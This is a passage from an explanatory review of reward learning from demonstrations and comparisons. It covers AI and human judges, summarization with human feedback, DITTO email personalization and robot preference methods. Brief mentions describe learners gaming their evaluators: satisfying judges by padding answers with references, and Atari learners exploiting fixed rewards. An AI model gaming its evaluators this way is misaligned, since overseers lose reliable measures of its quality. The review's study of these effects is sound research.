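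Suppose the judge compares a right and a wrong solution by the same model, always accepts the right one, and guesses when it accepts both. At these rates, it would pick the right solution 84% of the time for the weak model and about 59% for the strong one. A learner trained on this judge's comparisons would get less guidance as it improved.

Zhou and colleagues trace this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from there. Judges also tended to work out their own solution and compare. When they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, 39% of their written checks contained a mistake in their own solution.

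On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A poor judge can also have high accuracy if most of the answers it judges are correct. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with about 84% accuracy, but GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have done nearly as well. GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers with 89% accuracy, which is much stronger evidence of good judgment because the weak model was often wrong.

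Choi and colleagues measure how many human labels an AI judge saves by dividing the number needed to estimate a model's accuracy directly by the number needed to correct for the judge's mistakes. The ratio was 1.45 for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, so using Claude Sonnet 5 there would take four times as many human labels as using no judge. Even under idealized assumptions, the judge saved labels (a ratio above 1) in only 6 of the 56 pairings.

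Two other results are more encouraging. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models were about as accurate at checking a single answer as at producing one, but much better at choosing the right answer from a list. Comparing answers may therefore be easier than marking one, though some options in a list may be easy to rule out. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models of the same size from different families checked each other as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA's trivia questions, presumably because it knew facts the other model lacked.

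There is less evidence on human judges. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be better, whether or not the references were credible. A learner could easily satisfy such judges by adding references.

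*Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a collection of human preferences between AI answers and found that the two experts assigned to an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with the majority of crowd workers more often than with the majority of experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Ranking whole models by either group's labels gave the same order, but the choice of judges matters more for reward learning, which trains on the individual labels.

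People don't necessarily expect checking to be easier than doing. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, 72.7% of participants said they could solve the difficult problems on their own, and 68.2% said they could verify an answer. These figures are self-assessments, not test results. Fresh comparisons would require a demonstrator to compare attempts better than their own, and none of these studies had people do that and checked their answers against a known order.

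### Testing a judge before relying on one

A user can run that test on a small scale by having the judge compare pairs whose true order is known from another source, such as a timer, a game score or a much better performer. Some of the pairs should be well above the demonstrators' level. About 65 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 65% of the time from one who guesses. Testing each level of skill separately is useful because a judge who is right 90% of the time on clumsy attempts may be guessing on good ones. When that happens, new comparisons stop helping, and the user needs a better judge or a different source of reward.

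The test should also include pairs in which an appealing feature conflicts with real quality, such as a smooth but slow placement against a jerky but fast one. These pairs may be rare among the demonstrations, so a judge can get all of them wrong and still have high overall accuracy. They become common once a learner optimizes a reward that favors the appealing feature. Extra judges are worth paying for if they make different mistakes on these pairs.

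Some tasks have an easy check that needs little skill. A stopwatch and a camera are enough to compare mug placements at any speed, so the operator's eyesight need not limit the robot. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about mathematics teaching, argues that checking takes less effort than doing in such cases, but that on unfamiliar or research-level problems it requires nearly the full skill. It cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden, in which undergraduates judging whether a proof was valid could do poorly and rely on its format and symbols instead of its logic. Without an easy check, T-REX needs a judge who can order the demonstrations and whose mistakes don't consistently favor the wrong feature. To keep improving on fresh comparisons, a learner needs a judge who still does better than chance on the learner's latest attempts.

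## Do the results carry over to language models and robots?

Most of the evidence comes from Atari games and simulated walkers, where a program can practice for millions of steps and researchers can grade it with the true reward. Written text, such as an email, has no true reward, and a real robot arm can only practice in real time. Several groups have still reported learners that outperform their teachers on language and robot tasks, but the "teacher" is often a model trained to imitate the human demonstrators, not the demonstrators themselves.

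### Summaries that beat their writers

People who post long stories on Reddit often add a short summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 such posts and used the posters' summaries as demonstrations. They trained language models to clone these summaries and hired judges to compare pairs of summaries. They then fitted a reward to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry penalty and optimized it with PPO, adding a penalty for moving too far from the clone. The judges also compared summaries by the improved policies as these became available.

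The judges preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a clone ten times as large only 43% of the time, even though the clone always output its most likely next word, a method that had helped the chess models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 61% corresponds to a lead of 0.45, which is modest compared with the lead of 2 between the two mug attempts. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better. It also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, but the judges still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

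These models beat the average demonstration. The judges also rated summaries on a seven-point scale, and they gave full marks to 23% of the posters' summaries, 45% of the larger model's and 20% of its clone's. No model could beat the best demonstrations on this scale, because those already had full marks.

The posters were amateurs writing casually, while the judges had detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers. The result therefore shows careful judges improving on casual writers, and a professional summarizer would have been harder to beat. Human-written references can be very weak. On a set of news articles, the judges preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, and a model trained to imitate those references could already outdo them.

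Stiennon and colleagues note that they spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on judging summaries and could not spend as much on collecting high-quality demonstrations. Their model beat one trained to imitate free Reddit summaries, but a model trained to imitate carefully written ones, which they did not test, might have done as well.

These models are tiny by today's standards, and writing a better summary than a Reddit poster is no longer a hard test. But the method of cloning human examples, collecting comparisons and optimizing a learned reward became a standard way to finish training chat assistants.

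*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared a model more directly with its demonstrators. People answered questions with a text-based web browser, and a version of GPT-3 learned to do the same by imitating them. The final system draws several answers from this imitation model and submits the one that a reward model scores highest. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

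Here the comparisons only select among answers that the clone could already write. If the clone's answers were as good and as varied as the demonstrators', and every judgment were correct, the better of two answers would beat a demonstrator's two times out of three, and the best of nine would win 90% of the time. The actual win rate of 56% suggests that the clone was weaker than the people it copied, or that the reward model or the judges often picked the worse answer.

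### Ranking a user's emails above the model's drafts

Stiennon and colleagues published a collection of 64,832 comparisons. Nobody would supply that many to get emails written in their own style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced DITTO, which needs fewer than ten examples and produces the comparisons itself:

1. It fine-tunes the model briefly on the user's examples.
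2. The model writes ten drafts in response to each example's prompt.
3. A program labels the user's text as better than every draft, and later drafts as better than earlier ones.
4. The model trains on these comparisons and goes back to step 2.

Seven examples with ten drafts each yield 70 comparisons per round without a judge. LEOPARD, the method of Jason Brown and colleagues, also ranks demonstrations above everything the learner does, but it fits a separate reward. DITTO uses *direct preference optimization*, which reads a reward off the model itself:

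reward of a text = α log (its probability now / its probability under the starting model),

where α is a constant. The Bradley-Terry penalty then applies to these rewards. With α = 1, if training has made the user's email four times as likely as before and a draft half as likely, the formula gives the email a 4 / (4 + 0.5), or 89%, chance of winning. Training pushes this figure up by raising the email's probability and lowering the draft's.

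Shaikh and colleagues argue that this can take the model beyond its demonstrator. They define the best policy as the one with the highest J, which is expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from the starting model. Their lemma, adapted from the D-REX theorem, guarantees that the learner beats the demonstrations if

J(best) − V(demonstrations) > α D(learner, best) − α D(learner, start),

where V is the average true reward and D is the KL divergence. But their proof also implies that the learner's own average reward is exactly

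V(learner) = J(best) − α D(learner, best) + α D(learner, start).

Substituting this into the condition gives V(learner) > V(demonstrations), which is also the lemma's conclusion, so the condition gives no way to predict success. The D-REX theorem at least ties success to the accuracy of the learned reward.

Another assumption in the paper weakens the claim. Shaikh and colleagues define the user as the policy with the highest possible expected reward, which is why the program can label every draft as worse. Under this definition, no model can beat the user on average, only a handful of recorded emails that happen to fall below the user's usual standard.

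### What the email tests measured

Sixteen people, many of them PhD students, tried DITTO on emails. Each supplied four examples, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and then compared outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Clone fine-tuned on the same emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
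| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

DITTO beat the clone, but the study can't show whether it beat the participants, because they did not write their own emails for the new tasks.

The larger test can't show it either. It used emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, and GPT-4 picked whichever output was more like the author's real text. DITTO won 77% of comparisons and the clone 65%. An article clearer than the author would have written counts against the model, because it is a worse match. To test the claim, participants could write an email for each new task and, some weeks later, choose between their email and DITTO's without being told which is which.

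Fresh comparisons helped DITTO. When it drew all its drafts at the start instead of every round, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. This fits with Ibarz and colleagues' finding that learners on Atari exploited rewards that stayed fixed. Running DITTO for more than six rounds also made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted to so few examples.

One of the researchers also judged 500 pairs of drafts from the original model to test whether comparisons could replace demonstrations. Training on these pairs did not bring the model close to the DITTO version, which had learned from four emails. The drafts were so unlike the emails this person wanted that choosing between them conveyed little. Even when the drafts came from a model fine-tuned on the four emails, catching up took more than 500 comparisons. Only one person took part in this trial, but it shows that comparisons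 are of limited use until the learner produces something worth choosing.

### Robot arms that rank their own attempts

Attempts by a robot arm are easier to rank than emails, because the arm usually has to bring an object to a visible end state. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare attempts without a judge. Like D-REX, the method labels its own data, but it measures progress instead of adding noise.

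The program treats the frames of a successful demonstration as checkpoints that an attempt must pass in order. At each moment, it computes a progress score that rises toward 1 as the attempt completes the sequence. The score for a clip is

progress at the end of the clip − progress at its start.

The program scores each attempt against 10 to 40 demonstrations and keeps the highest score, so an attempt scores well if it closely follows any one of them. In each pair of clips, it labels the one with the higher score as better, and it drops pairs with similar scores. The policy then trains directly on these labels, much as in DITTO.

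The subtraction prevents the familiar mistake of rewarding the arm for hovering near the goal. Suppose one clip shows the arm moving a mug from 20% to 50% progress, and another shows it hovering at 90%. Adding up the progress at every step would favor the hovering clip, while subtraction gives the moving clip 0.3 and the hovering clip zero. On a cube-lifting task, training on the summed scores gave a 32% success rate, and training on the differences gave 96.7%.

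Luu and colleagues started from a cloned policy that succeeded about 40% of the time and recorded 500 of its attempts on each task. The table shows success rates in simulation after training on comparisons. The last three columns differ in how many demonstrations the program included among the clips it compared. The progress scores relied on demonstrations in every case.

| Task | Clone | Own attempts only | With 40 demonstrations | With 120 demonstrations |
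|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 44.0% | 32.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Put a can in a bin | 42.7% | 64.7% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 39.3% | 51.3% | 56.7% | 72.0% |

Comparing only the robot's own attempts helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. Much of the gain came from comparing these attempts with human ones, so the improved policies still depend heavily on the operators.

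The clone is also a weak baseline, because the researchers deliberately trained it to only about 40% success. They don't report how well a clone fully trained on the demonstrations alone would have done. Further cloning on a mixture of the demonstrations and all 500 attempts barely helped, but that mixture contained many failures.

The people who steered the simulated arms are harder to beat. Luu and colleagues report no success rate for them, but the method needs recordings that finish the task, and no policy can have a higher success rate than those recordings. The robot could still be faster. The scoring might even encourage speed, since clips have a fixed length and a quicker arm makes more progress in each one. But the published results give success rates and no completion times.

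*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) used similar losses to teach real robots to fold clothes the way a particular user likes. For each folding style, the robots trained on 60 recordings of the preferred way and 60 of a way the user didn't want. Contrasting the two worked better than fine-tuning a cloned policy on the preferred recordings alone. Here too the policy can't outscore the demonstrator, because a complete and correct fold earns the maximum score of 1.

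### When the controls hold the demonstrator back

A demonstrator may be slow because of the equipment rather than a lack of skill. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who steer a robot arm with a game controller that moves it along one axis at a time. The robot can move along all its axes at once, so it could do the task in one smooth motion that nobody could demonstrate with the controller.

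Their method uses no rankings and builds on an earlier method that learns how close each state is to the goal. In a demonstration that reaches the goal, a state 10 steps from the end gets a value of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and a state 30 steps from the end gets about 0.21. The reward for a move is the increase in this value. This reward doesn't depend on the demonstrator's actions, but the earlier method trains the network to give zero to any state the demonstrator never visited, so it assigns no value to a shortcut through those states.

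The new method, LfCD-GRIP, fills in the missing values. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it ten moves later, 10 steps from the goal. The program values the states in between as if they were 28, 26, 24 steps away and so on, so each move counts as much as two of the demonstrator's. The middle of the shortcut gets 0.36 instead of zero. The program runs the network several times with random parts switched off to decide which states can anchor a shortcut. It accepts a state if the outputs agree about as well as they do on the demonstrations.

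On a grid, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and needed 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, while all the competing methods averaged more than 32. In a maze, the learner could accelerate ten times as hard as the demonstrator. The demonstrator averaged 264 steps, LfCD-GRIP averaged 103, and the earlier method without the filled-in values averaged 113. About 94% of the gain in the maze therefore came from the basic progress reward and the freedom to accelerate harder.

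SSRR, the noise-ranking method of Chen and colleagues, failed to learn a successful policy from such demonstrations. Li and colleagues say that methods like SSRR and T-REX assume the data already contain near-optimal behavior, but T-REX's results on HalfCheetah contradict this claim. The slowness affects every recording, which is a more serious problem for these methods.

The simulated demonstrators were programs that the researchers had deliberately slowed down, so beating them shows that the learner used its extra freedom, not that it had more skill. In the other experiment, people demonstrated how to grasp and lift a cube by steering a simulated arm with the controller. Li and colleagues trained a policy in the simulator and ran it on a real arm, where it took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a clone. They call this ten times faster, but it is about eight times faster.

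They didn't time the people, only the clone. The clone copied the people's one-axis movements, so the people probably took about as long, and the robot very likely beat the recorded demonstrations. It may not have beaten the best the people could do, because they might also have lifted the cube in 12 seconds if they had guided the arm by hand, as in the dish-clearing experiment of Yao and colleagues.

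### Copying successes instead of ranking attempts

When a task has a clear end state, a robot can also improve by copying the attempts that worked. Luu and colleagues used GR00T N1.7, a robot model with 3 billion parameters, to compare this approach with their own method. The model learned ten two-part household tasks in simulation from five demonstrations each, then made 20 attempts at each.

The cloned policy succeeded 50.5% of the time. Training it further on the demonstrations and its 75 successful attempts raised this to 64.8%, while training it on progress comparisons instead raised it to 72.1%. So knowing only which attempts succeeded was enough for about two-thirds of the gain. Training on comparisons improved the policy more with the same practice because it could also use the good parts of failed attempts. It also didn't need the simulator to report success.

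Neither approach helped with putting two moka pots on a stove. None of the 20 attempts succeeded, and the success rate stayed at or below 3.3%.

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence used the outcomes of attempts to train π\*0.6, a model for real robots. The robot learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people who take over during an attempt. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and a network learns from these labels to judge whether an action brought success closer. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest, the company reported more than twice as many successes per hour as before the robot practiced. As in most of the robot experiments above, that is a gain over the policy the robot started with, not over the people who steered it.

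### What differs between settings

Practice takes far less time and effort in games than on robots. T-REX's 50 million frames per Atari game amount to nearly ten days at the usual 60 frames a second, but a computer can run them much faster. On a real arm, 500 attempts at the mug task could take 2.6 hours, and someone would have to put the mug back each time. Robot methods therefore rely more on demonstrations. When Luu and colleagues gave a reinforcement learning method about as much practice as their own method, it did worse. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training in a simulator, which works only if the simulator is accurate enough. Language models can write a draft in seconds, but reinforcement learning on the larger summary model still took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

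It is easier to tell whether a robot has succeeded with a cube than whether a summary is good. Before learned rewards, researchers often graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their judges on about 57% of pairs of summaries written by clones. On pairs written by the model trained on comparisons, ROUGE agreed about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the team's learned rewards still agreed 62% of the time.

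Similarity to the demonstrations may stop being a useful measure once the learner is better than the demonstrators. This matters for DITTO, which ranks the user's text above every draft, and for the progress scores of Luu and colleagues, which compare the robot's camera images with those of the operators. A robot arm that found a better route through positions no operator used could get a low score. LfCD-GRIP avoids this problem for shortcuts that rejoin the demonstrated path.

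Judges don't have that limitation as long as they can still tell which attempt is better. Stiennon and colleagues kept comparing their judges' choices with their own. The judges agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Nakano and colleagues required their model to collect references so that people could check its facts more easily.
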